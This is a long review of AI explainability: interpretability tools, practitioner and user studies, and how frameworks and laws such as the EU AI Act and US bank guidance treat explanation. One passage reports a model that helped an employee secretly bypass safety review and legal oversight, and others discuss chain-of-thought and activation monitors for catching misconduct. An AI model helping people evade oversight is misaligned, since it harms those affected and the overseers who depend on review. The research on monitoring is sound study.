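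Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, helped another model predict the results of reruns. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Three of the four researchers helped develop the autoencoder, which makes their negative result more convincing. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, but on models that researchers had trained to hide something.

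According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor built on written descriptions of activations could raise many false alarms across millions of conversations if those descriptions contain invented details.

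Most companies that deploy language models cannot use these tools themselves, because they access the model through a supplier and never see its activations. The shop could read the activations of a downloadable model, but for a closed model it would depend on the supplier.

### Is the standard for human decision-makers enough?

Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's blog post, argues that most decisions companies make with generative AI need only as much explanation as people expect from human decision-makers. A loan officer can't list everything that influenced her or say how much each factor weighed. US law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the decision, but not to explain how the officer's brain produced it.

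Debevoise separates five things a company might explain: the process and the part people played in it, the design of the model, the data, the model's inner workings, and the main factors behind a decision. A company can describe the process and design, and usually much of the data. It can't fully explain a language model's inner workings, but Debevoise thinks this seldom matters if the company can give the main factors.

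The weak point is how the company would learn those factors. Debevoise supposes that a tool for scoring CVs could name the two factors that counted most, but also warns that a model's account of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". That warning is too strong, given the evidence that such accounts help predict behaviour. Still, the company could not rely on the model's account alone and would have to test the stated factors by rerunning the tool.

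Comparing models with people also suggests that models should meet a higher standard. A company can easily have a model decide the same case 20 times with one line of the file removed, which it can't do with a loan officer. A flaw in a widely used model may also affect everyone who applies, rather than only the applicants one officer handles. The officer can be questioned and held responsible, while the model's answers to further questions raise the same doubts as its first explanation.

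Critics of unfaithful explanations go further and argue that a plausible but false account is worse than none, because a manager who believes it may stop investigating when she would otherwise know she had to. Young warns that monitoring incomplete reasoning gives "a false sense of security". Kaur and colleagues' study of interpretability tools gives some support to this worry, because data scientists who saw scrambled charts were no less willing to deploy the model.

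The argument is strongest when readers treat the explanation as evidence of cause and cannot check it. It is weaker for the refund, because the customer can dispute the cited clause whatever happened inside the model. Unfaithful reasoning can also help catch misconduct. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought remain informative for monitoring even if they do not fully reflect the model's computation. If an agent writes that it plans to ignore the refund policy, a monitor should act on that, but the absence of such a statement is not evidence that the agent followed the policy.

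### What deploying teams use instead

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give only indirect evidence of what teams deploying AI want instead of explanations, because they mostly record what teams do and which information they value. Research by Pan and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Stack Overflow suggests that teams want human review, tight limits on agents, audits and benchmarks, and output that is easy to verify.

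All these measures help people judge whether an output is right or limit the damage if it is wrong. The shop, for example, might let the agent approve small refunds and have every refusal sent to an employee. She could read the policy and decide the case herself, without knowing why the agent refused.

Developers still need to know the cause of a fault to fix it. In another case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight because a line in its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Human review might have caught each bad answer, but the developers would have had to find that line to stop the model from producing more.

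## Do developers value interpretability more than end users, and why?

Developers use explanations of models more than end users do, mainly to find faults. The evidence that developers also value interpretability more is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. The claim sounds plausible partly because common kinds of explanation, such as lists of SHAP values, suit someone who can inspect and change a model. End users and decision subjects often want reasons too, but different ones.

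### The interviews behind the claim

*What AI Practitioners Say about Human-AI Trust* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2022) reports preliminary interviews with five practitioners whose systems support decisions in fields such as finance and law. One, who worked on explainable AI at a large company, gave the most direct statement of the claim that developers value interpretability more than end users do. This practitioner called explanations a tool for developers rather than direct users, because they help developers understand their models and judge how far to trust the output. Two others said the importance of explanations depends on the context and the user, and one of them added that explanations really matter for trust when users doubt a decision.

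The first interviewee was describing who can use an explanation, not who wants one. A doctor might badly want to know why a model recommends surgery but be unable to use a chart designed for engineers.

For a fuller study, *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and seven decision subjects. Five of the practitioners have the same roles, backgrounds and projects as the five from 2022, so they are almost certainly the same people, and the second study doesn't independently confirm the first. The researchers recruited through colleagues, friends, events and social media. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service. Four had a background in computing or engineering, so they may have understood technical explanations better than most applicants would. The researchers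 did not interview any end users, such as the recruiters and loan officers who see a system's recommendations, so the study can't show whether developers value interpretability more than end users do.

The practitioners disagreed about the value of explanations. Three thought explaining a recommendation could affect trust, because it helps people judge its quality. A fourth pointed out that people trust cars and planes without knowing how they work. Two more doubted that explanations add much to anyone's understanding. One of them, apparently the person who had called explanations a developers' tool, said the latest methods are often too complex for laypeople.

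Only three of the seven decision subjects brought up transparency when discussing trust. Two said explanations were complex. The third said people with time to go through the explanations would have made the decision themselves. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that decision subjects don't see how transparency could affect their trust, because explanations are hard to understand and seldom give them anything to act on.

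That conclusion rests on very few people, and the interviewers asked about trust. A rejected applicant may want reasons so that she can dispute the decision, without expecting to trust the system more. The interviews give some support to this reading. The loan applicant wanted to "negotiate" with the system by pointing out things it had missed. Others complained that it treated them as "statistics" or "filtered out" people like them. Practitioners also wanted more interaction with AI systems, but so that users could explore a recommendation and ask for more explanation.

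### Trust in the people behind a system

According to Vereschak and colleagues, trust in the people around a system influenced trust in the AI more than the system's features did. Three practitioners emphasised users' trust in the development team. One of them said that when users help to design a system, trust exists before the system does. Two mentioned the experience of other users, such as a report that 90% of 10,000 users found the AI's feedback interesting. A job applicant said that trust in a system goes together with trust in the employer using it, and that the employer should at least tell applicants it is in use.

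Eight of the 14 interviewees said certification would affect their trust in a system. Five of the decision subjects cared about who issued the certificate, so certification partly replaces the need to trust the developer with a need to trust the certifier.

The researchers inferred that people matter more than features from what interviewees emphasised, rather than asking anyone to rank the two. They also chose to write mainly about points where the two groups differed, leaving out shared views on topics such as performance and errors. The finding is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much more people matter.

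Trust in people can also be misplaced. One decision subject said that Elon Musk's media presence led people to trust Tesla's products even when the products didn't benefit them. Someone who relies on a developer's reputation still needs a reason to think the developer has earned it. Openness about how the team worked, for instance how it had prepared the data, could provide that reason. Three practitioners wanted to be open in this way, but no decision subjects raised the idea.

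### Who uses explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) gives better evidence about how explanations are used. It draws on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the researchers asked the other 30 or so about deployed explanations. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, so they were probably more interested in explainability than the average company.

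Engineers and data scientists were by far the most common audience for explanations of single predictions, which they used to check models before release.

| What the model did | Who received the explanation |
|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Loan officers |
| Assessed insurance risks | Risk analysts |
| Detected malicious reviews | Content moderators |
| Planned cash distribution | Engineers |
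| Detected smiles | Engineers |
| Analysed the sentiment of text | Engineers responsible for quality |
| Predicted access to Medicare | Engineers |
| Detected objects in content moderation | Engineers responsible for quality |

Bhatt and colleagues describe loan officers and content moderators as domain experts, but these people are also end users because they work directly with a model's output. Explanations therefore reached end users in three of the eight examples. They never reached decision subjects, such as the borrowers or the people whose reviews the model flagged. The examples are a selection, so the proportions mean little, but the clearest divide seems to be between people inside an organisation and people outside it.

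Organisations had several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Explanations often conflicted with what experts knew, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. An engineer can use such a conflict to look for a fault, but a bank that sent the same explanation to a customer would be giving her an absurd reason for a refusal. Some explanations took too long to compute in real time. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations could help an outsider reconstruct private data. These reasons concern what companies can safely provide, so they don't show that customers would have been uninterested.

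In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Practitioners might use LIME or Shapley values for technical and legal audiences, but they had no standard methods for end users. Ten said it was hard to communicate with non-technical people, and seven complained of a lack of standard approaches.

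Explanation methods were better established for engineers than for end users, but far from universal. Seven participants described end users as their audience, and five of them had no standard practice. Eight described engineers as their audience (one participant named both). The researchers record no standard practice for four of these eight, although two of the four mentioned Shapley values elsewhere in their interviews.

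### Why developers get more out of explanations

Developers can use an explanation to change the model. If it shows that a loan model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, a developer can remove the postcode, retrain the model and compare the results. A loan officer can only override the decision, and the applicant is unlikely to move house. Bhatt and colleagues describe data scientists who were not yet using explanation tools and mostly wanted help with this kind of work. They hoped to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One had 60 features and wondered whether five would work as well.

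*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports how 22 practitioners from 20 companies interpret their models. They examined individual cases, especially ones where the model might behave oddly, looked at which features drove its decisions, and compared successive versions. Hardly any end user would read as far as the fifth or sixth feature on a list, but one interviewee said that the surprises start around there and that the most important features are usually banal.

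Developers also have more training than end users, and they can spend days on a single model. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, showed LIME and SHAP to 17 computer science students and professionals. The more experienced participants generally found the methods easy to understand, while only one of the less experienced did. Half of the more experienced group thought the methods would help at least somewhat in finding faults, and the other half were neutral. The less experienced participants were uncertain or sceptical.

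Training helps people read an explanation, but it doesn't guarantee they will learn anything from it. In another survey, Weber gave 21 people a model of Californian house prices and planted faults in the data. He replaced the income figures in a quarter of the records for more expensive houses, and swapped the labels for longitude and the number of households. As a result, latitude appeared to matter a great deal to price and longitude hardly at all. Only two participants found a fault using SHAP, and only one using LIME. On the whole, the participants still felt they understood the model and were confident in it. Two thirds were computer science students, so professionals might do better, but Kaur and colleagues found similar overconfidence among working data scientists. Weber suspects that experienced people mostly use these methods to confirm what they already believe.

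Developers have to answer for a model's failures, and they often need explanations to get it approved. In financial companies, internal risk and legal teams review models before release. Some of the developers Hong and colleagues interviewed worked with auditors from the start, writing a document that explained every feature and why using it would not break the law. For one developer, interpretability was partly a way to win over colleagues. He had spent years giving auditors charts and information that they could pass on to their superiors, and once they trusted his team, the team had more freedom in choosing models.

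Like developers, some end users want to know the reasons behind a model's output because they must justify decisions based on it. An interviewee who worked on oil pumps explained that stopping a pump costs money, so a manager will ask why it was stopped. An operator who stopped a pump on a model's recommendation would need to give a better reason than the recommendation itself.

The study by Hong and colleagues probably overstates developers' interest in interpretability, because the researchers invited only people who had dealt with interpretability problems or needed to communicate a model's results.

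### What end users and decision subjects want to know

An end user mainly needs to know whether to act on an output. A developer who worked on a model for lung cancer treatment told Hong and colleagues that physicians almost always look for an explanation of its predictions. Another, who worked on models for patient care, had learned that doctors wanted to know which aspects of a patient's condition they could change. The doctors already had five things they always checked, and a ranking of 200 features was no use to them. It took several discussions to find out which features to show them.

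Bank staff wanted explanations for a more commercial reason. One interviewee said sales representatives are often even more curious than customers about why the model refused a loan, because they want to turn the refusal into an approval. An explanation may help a customer who could qualify by paying off a small debt. It may also tempt staff to adjust an application until it passes, which is a reason to check how they use the explanations.

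These are developers' second-hand accounts of their users, but they describe particular requests that changed what the developers built. They are good evidence that end users in medicine and banking care about the reasons for a system's output.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, spoke to 18 professionals who had developed, bought, evaluated or used AI and autonomous systems, many of them for military purposes. At least 11 wanted to know about the data a system used or to see how its outputs changed with its inputs. Fewer wanted to understand its inner workings. Several preferred to "poke around" by trying a system on different cases. Others wanted access to the developers. One analyst had found it very helpful to sit next to a developer and ask what he called dumb questions, though he knew this was often unrealistic.

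A theoretical argument supports people who would rather try a system than have it explained. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, whereas being able to run the system at will is both. For Shen, trusting a system means expecting it to behave in a specified way, such as staying accurate on a new group of patients. A person who can run it on any input can collect evidence about that directly, while someone who understands its mechanism still has to work out how it will behave. Shen grants that interpretability can still help with debugging, reduce the amount of test data needed, and be useful when people can't say in advance exactly what they want from a system.

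Shen's argument works best for people who have access to the system and realistic cases to try. A hospital, for example, can run a diagnostic model on last year's patients. A rejected borrower depends on what the bank tells her because she can't run its model. If she could, she might discover by trial and error what would get her approved, which is more than she would learn from many explanations.

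An applicant turned down by a bank needs a way to contest the decision. Suppose the bank tells her that "length of employment" counted against her. That explanation becomes useful when she also learns that the bank recorded her job as starting in 2025 instead of 2015, and that a named employee can correct the record and rerun the application. A full account of the model's calculations would not help her if it left out the recorded start date.

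People with different levels of knowledge may also want different kinds of explanation. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) had seven friends and neighbours submit imaginary loan applications to an AI system that offered several kinds of explanation. Novices preferred simple explanations with some context, while more experienced participants appreciated technical detail. With so few participants and no real loans, the study is little more than an illustration. One participant, who worked in marketing, wanted to ask the system questions, much as the decision subjects in the 2024 interviews wanted to respond.

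### Evidence that other people value explanations as much

The closest thing to a direct comparison contradicts the claim that developers value interpretability more than end users. In the largest of the three surveys, Weber asked people how much they wanted explanations of software. Ninety-six participants rated nine applications that use AI, including navigation, online search and predictive policing. Another 116 also rated five ordinary programs, such as email and web browsers. About half of the participants were students.

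Participants who were less comfortable with technology wanted explanations of AI and ordinary software equally. Those with more technical knowledge, especially those with a background in computer science, wanted less explanation of ordinary software but about as much explanation of AI as everyone else. Presumably they already had a good idea of how a browser works but not of how a model ranks search results. On this evidence, technical people don't want AI explained more than others do.

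The technical participants answered the survey as users of these products, which is an important limitation. The same participant might want far more explanation of a model she had to repair. Weber also gives no figures for the differences between groups.

Members of the public also say they value interpretability. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how important it was that people could explain an AI system's decisions in non-technical terms, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important". Across a wide range of applications, the average rating was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. In an earlier sample, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2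 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

When members of the public had to choose between accuracy and explainability, they favoured accuracy on average. In two of the studies, with 1,456 participants in total, people moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. The average preference for accuracy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many participants probably favoured explainability.

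People rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high, but they were also more willing to give it up for accuracy. These answers are compatible because someone awaiting a cancer diagnosis can want an explanation more than someone sorting holiday photos does, and still care most that the diagnosis is correct. In the larger of the two studies, the stakes had an extremely small effect on the choice between interpretability and accuracy.

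Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have favoured accuracy, because they defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes. The extremes of the slider were also unrealistic, since nobody would deploy a system that is always wrong. More importantly for the claim about developers, the studies included no developers for comparison. In a survey by Jakesch and colleagues that did make such a comparison, the public rated transparency as more important than practitioners did.

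Only about half of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. The researchers had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting. Four interviewees said that they did not care or need to know how a system works, and three explicitly said that they wanted to know.

These answers did not divide by whether someone was a developer or a user. A system developer said, "I don't care much about the details of the algorithms." An analyst who had also been an end user said, "I don't like using something that I can't explain," because he had to present the results to a commander. Sixteen of the 18 people had worked in more than one role, so their answers can't be separated into figures for developers and end users. The answers suggest that a person's task at the time matters more than their job title.

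End users can also overvalue explanations. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* is an opinion piece by two consultants who believe that explanation methods help developers more than end users. Yet on some of their projects, clients preferred to work from an explanation method's simplified results rather than the model itself, even though those results were much less accurate. The consultants think this was because the explanations were simple and because clients liked results that confirmed their beliefs. These are a company's anecdotes about its own clients, but they suggest that those clients cared about explanations.

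### Whether explanations improve users' decisions

End users might reasonably ignore explanations that don't help them decide. Experiments on whether explanations help have had mixed results. Hoffman and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found explanations improved people's performance on a simple judgement task, and that Lage and colleagues (2019) found explanations helped people verify an AI's recommendation and predict whether a change to the input would alter it. Both studies used simplified tasks in place of real work.

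Other experiments found that interpretability didn't help or was harmful. Hong and colleagues cite two examples. In one, by Bussone and colleagues, users of clinical decision-support systems tended to rely too much on the system's recommendation instead of their own expertise. The other, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, suggests that showing people how a model works may make them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations made doctors more confident in the AI but apparently no more likely to agree with it.

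These results are easier to reconcile if explanations can make people accept more advice, both correct and wrong. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments, so rejecting wrong advice always leads her to the correct one. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the AI's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Explanations raise those rates to 90% and 70%.

| | Right decisions per 100 when the AI is right 80 times | Right decisions per 100 when the AI is right 50 times |
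|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 | 70 |
| With explanations | 78 | 60 |

Explanations slightly improve the doctor's results when the AI is usually right, even though she accepts far more of its mistakes. When the AI is right only half the time, they make her results much worse. If an experiment reported only overall accuracy, explanations could therefore appear helpful in one hospital and harmful in another. Researchers need to report how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they accept wrong advice.

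A useful explanation would make the doctor more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. It is most likely to do this when she can check it against something she knows. If the explanation for recommending a drug is that the patient has no allergies, and she knows he has one, she can spot the mistake. If the explanation is only that "laboratory values" contributed 40% of the score, she has nothing to check, and the number may just make the advice look more scientific.

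### Which version of the claim survives

Developers use technical explanations of predictive models more than end users do, and interviews by Bhatt et al. and Habiba et al. support this. A good reason for the difference is that developers can fix the problems they find. Experienced developers also find such explanations easier to read, though many people with technical training still miss serious faults.

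The evidence does not support the broader claim that developers value interpretability more. In Weber's survey, technical and non-technical people wanted AI explained about equally, and developers themselves report that doctors and bank staff press them for reasons. A narrower claim may be true: developers may care more about following how a model turns inputs into outputs, while other people care more about the reasons for a particular decision. None of these studies tested this by asking the developers, end users and decision subjects of one system the same question. A good test would have each person choose between an explanation of how the model works, the reasons for one decision, test results and the name of someone to call, because people who don't have to choose tend to say that everything is important.

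The answer may also differ for language models, which most of these studies do not cover. A team that builds a customer-service agent on another company's closed model can edit the agent's instructions and test it, but can't examine or retrain the model. Much of the reason a technical explanation is more useful to a developer than to a doctor therefore doesn't apply to that team.

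## How do these criteria match formal frameworks and laws?

The main frameworks and laws cover reliability, transparency, fairness and explanation, but they divide them up differently than practitioners do. They also include duties that practitioners rarely mention, such as giving people a way to challenge a decision. Few of these duties yet bind a company that makes a loan model or a hospital tool, because most of the frameworks are voluntary and the European Union (EU) has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

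### Which versions apply in December 2026

| Text | Current version | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's ethics guidelines | 2019 | Voluntary |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised in 2024 | Non-binding recommendation |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0 (2023), with a successor in draft | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Voluntary, but auditors can certify companies against it |
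| EU AI Act | 2024, amended in July 2026 | Law, with rules for high-risk systems starting in 2027 and 2028 |

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. They cover human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness (including diversity and non-discrimination), effects on society and the environment, and accountability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted similar principles the same year. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) describes such guidelines as soft law, which can guide companies without binding them.

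NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and able to recover from attacks, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The instruction does not mention fairness or bias by name, so it does not require NIST to drop fairness from the list.

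On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but the OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, explains in its own guidance that the term covers the technologies the government previously called AI. The framework is therefore not limited to systems that outperform people. Version 1.0 remains the finished version until NIST adopts a final text of 2.0.

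The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe in ISO/IEC 42001 how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing impacts and keeping records. They also publish documents on specific topics, such as bias and the robustness of neural networks.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its obligations start in stages. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment systems. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the obligations start on 2 August 2028, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The sepsis tool would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply.

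Other parts of the Act already apply. Companies must help their staff understand the AI they use, and national authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although some countries still had to set up those authorities. Providers, the Act's term for those who develop a system and put it on the market, also have to mark AI-generated content, but according to the law firm VdA, the start of that duty was postponed to 2 December 2026.

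### Where each criterion appears

| Criterion | EU expert group | OECD | NIST 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Requirement 2, technical robustness and safety | Principle 1.4, robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable | Controls on testing and monitoring (A.6.2) | Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Transparency | Requirement 4, transparency | Principle 1.3, transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent | Information for users and others (A.8) | Article 13, information for deployers; Article 50, notices and marking |
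| Fairness | Requirement 5, diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Principle 1.2, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Assessment of effects on individuals and groups (A.5) | Article 10, checking data for bias |
| Explanation | Part of requirement 4 | Part of principle 1.3 | Explainable and interpretable | No control of its own; a possible objective in Annex C | Article 14, overseers' ability to interpret outputs; Article 86, explanation of individual decisions |

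Kennedy-Mayo and Gord compared the texts from the expert group, the OECD and NIST, and found that they share nine characteristics: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. These include all four criteria in the table, as well as privacy, which often comes first in surveys of practitioners.

The three organisations also accept that improving one characteristic may weaken another. The OECD notes that requiring explainability can reduce accuracy or harm privacy and security. NIST warns that organisations "can face difficult decisions in balancing these characteristics". None of the three ranks the characteristics, because the right balance depends on the setting. A team deciding between a fairer model and a more accurate one can therefore choose either and still follow any of these texts. In interviews by Boufaied and colleagues,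 practitioners most often put the model's performance first.

### Where the words don't match

"Transparency" covers several duties to different people. Suppose a supplier sells a loan model to a bank, which the AI Act would call a deployer because it uses the system in its work. Under Article 13, the supplier must give the bank instructions that cover the model's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 13 doesn't require the supplier to tell loan applicants anything, but Article 26 requires the bank to tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 50 covers chatbots and AI-generated content. The expert group includes all of this under transparency, along with records of how developers built the system.

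NIST and many practitioners use "interpretability" in nearly opposite ways. In NIST's framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. In the interviews about natural language processing, most people tied interpretability to the model itself. An engineer might offer a short rule list as proof that a model is interpretable, while an auditor who follows NIST would want to know what a score of 0.7 means for a loan officer.

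Practitioners might use "explanation" for two duties in the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the outputs correctly and override them. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart might help a trained overseer, but a rejected loan applicant needs to know which facts about her affected the decision and whether the bank had them right.

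Article 86 is close to the standard that Debevoise proposed for generative AI. It does not require an account of the model's inner workings, but it leaves the company with the same problem of finding out what the main factors were.

Most practitioners treat reliability as one criterion, but formal frameworks and laws divide it into several requirements. If an agent breaks after a supplier upgrades its model, for example, the AI Act's requirements on robustness (Article 15), risk management (Article 9) and monitoring after release (Article 72) could all apply. NIST likewise separates "valid and reliable" from "safe" and from "secure and resilient". This lets auditors check each property in turn, but it can leave three departments in a company each handling part of the same fault. Neither the Act nor NIST's framework sets a minimum score for accuracy or consistency. Article 15 requires an "appropriate"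 level of accuracy, so the team still has to decide how many errors to accept.

The expert group and the AI Act both make human oversight a separate requirement. Practitioners seldom name it as a criterion, yet most of the agent teams in the study by Pan and colleagues depended on it. These teams treated human review as a way to make a system reliable, so they would not list it among the qualities they look for.

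Fairness is the criterion with the weakest match. The AI Act has no article on fair outcomes and names no fairness metric. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. This resembles how some practitioners defined fairness, as balanced data, and it has the same weakness, because a model trained on balanced data can still treat groups very differently.

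A team that wants to compare groups may lack the data because European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment extends the legal basis for processing data to detect certain biases. This should make it easier for teams to keep a sensitive attribute for testing while leaving it out of the model's inputs.

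### What practitioners seldom mention

Practitioners endorse environmental and social aims when a researcher lists them, but seldom raise them unprompted. Most practitioners surveyed by Khan and colleagues endorsed sustainability, for example, but few people mentioned the environment when Olson and colleagues asked them to describe problems in their own words.

One likely reason is that a single team has little control over these effects. A team that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model never sees the electricity bill for training it. The AI Act also requires little of that team. Developers of general-purpose models must document energy use, but the Act mostly leaves the environmental effects of other systems to voluntary codes.

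Practitioners also say little about redress, which lets people contest a decision and have a wrong one corrected. The expert group includes redress under accountability, and the OECD wants people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its output. But in the Mozilla study of transparency, only one builder commented on what the people subject to decisions received.

Redress is easy to overlook because practitioners mostly judge whether a system is good enough to release, and redress matters after the system has got someone's case wrong. Accurate systems need it too, because a model that is right 99% of the time will still make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 loan decisions, and the applicants will know facts that the bank does not. The loan applicant who told Vereschak and colleagues about wanting to "negotiate" with the system was asking for something like redress.

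Under the AI Act, a person who is refused a loan can complain to a national authority (Article 85) and ask for an explanation (Article 86), but neither article obliges the bank to reconsider its decision. For that, she would have to rely on other laws or on the bank's own appeals process.

### What the frameworks treat thinly

In interviews, practitioners and decision subjects often judged a system by the people behind it. The frameworks treat this as accountability, which a company shows through named roles, records and audits. A bank can check all of these and still not know whether the supplier's engineers would admit a fault. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to assessing the team because it covers the organisation rather than a single product, but auditors using it mainly examine procedures.

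Regulators have good reason not to go further and base rules on a buyer's trust in a team. That trust usually comes from working with the team, which an inspector can't reproduce in a two-day visit. It also favours companies the buyer already knows, so such a rule would put competent newcomers at a disadvantage.

The frameworks give equally little guidance on types of model. For models that nobody can explain, the expert group recommends that the developer instead document the data and the process and let auditors examine them. That is sensible advice for a deep network or a language model, but it doesn't help a team choose between a readable model and a complex one.

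The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, while its rules for high-risk systems depend on how the system is used. Providers of a decision tree and a neural network that score the same loan applicants have the same duties, provided that both models learned from data. The Act does not count rules written entirely by hand as AI. Regulating by use is reasonable because the use largely determines who needs an explanation, but providers still have to work out which kind of explanation suits their model.

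### How US banking regulators scale their scrutiny

US banking regulators consider both the model and its use. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theory.

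A bank first considers a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and problems with its data. The bank then considers materiality, which depends on exposure (how much business relies on the output) and purpose (what the model is for). The bank should test and oversee riskier and more material models more thoroughly. The table applies this to three invented models.

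| Model | Inherent risk | Materiality | Likely scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model for $20 billion of mortgages | Lower | High | Thorough testing and expert review |
| Boosted ensemble for the same mortgages | Higher | High | The most demanding tests and review |
| Deep network that picks who receives a newsletter | Higher | Low | Mainly monitoring, in case the bank starts using it for something more important |

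The newsletter model is the hardest of the three to explain, but it gets the least attention because little depends on it. This agrees with Poretschkin and colleagues, who based the need for transparency on how people use a system. The banking regulators, unlike Poretschkin and colleagues, also treat complexity itself as a risk, so the boosted ensemble faces more scrutiny than the additive model for the same mortgages.

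Before using a model, a bank normally validates it, which involves assessing its design and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank then monitors the model in use. The regulators note that studying a model's theoretical construction may be impractical in some cases, and that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may work better. A bank can therefore use interpretability as one kind of evidence when judging a model, but not every model has to be interpretable.

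The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model and get the bank to change it where necessary. They need relevant expertise, independence from the developers, and enough standing in the bank to be heard. The last condition addresses a common complaint among practitioners, who often lack the authority to act on the problems they see.

When a bank buys a model, the supplier may withhold the code, data or method. The regulators still expect the bank to understand in outline how the model works, check its results against real outcomes and keep monitoring it. A bank that follows this advice could notice when a supplier's update makes the model worse, even if the update is unannounced.

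This approach has a serious gap on fairness, because the regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A large bank that uses a model to screen 300 people a year for small emergency loans could reasonably treat the model as immaterial, even though an applicant who is wrongly refused might lose her home. Other US laws fill part of the gap by banning discrimination in lending and requiring lenders to give reasons for refusals. The AI Act addresses the risk to applicants by classing the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever the size of the loan book.

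The guidance is also weaker than its level of detail suggests. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable, so regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators base the guidance on 15 years of supervision and feedback from the industry. That experience is relevant, but it is not a test of whether banks that follow the method end up with fewer bad models, and banks have an interest in lighter rules.

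The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them. On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) filled part of this gap by introducing a framework to help examiners evaluate such systems.

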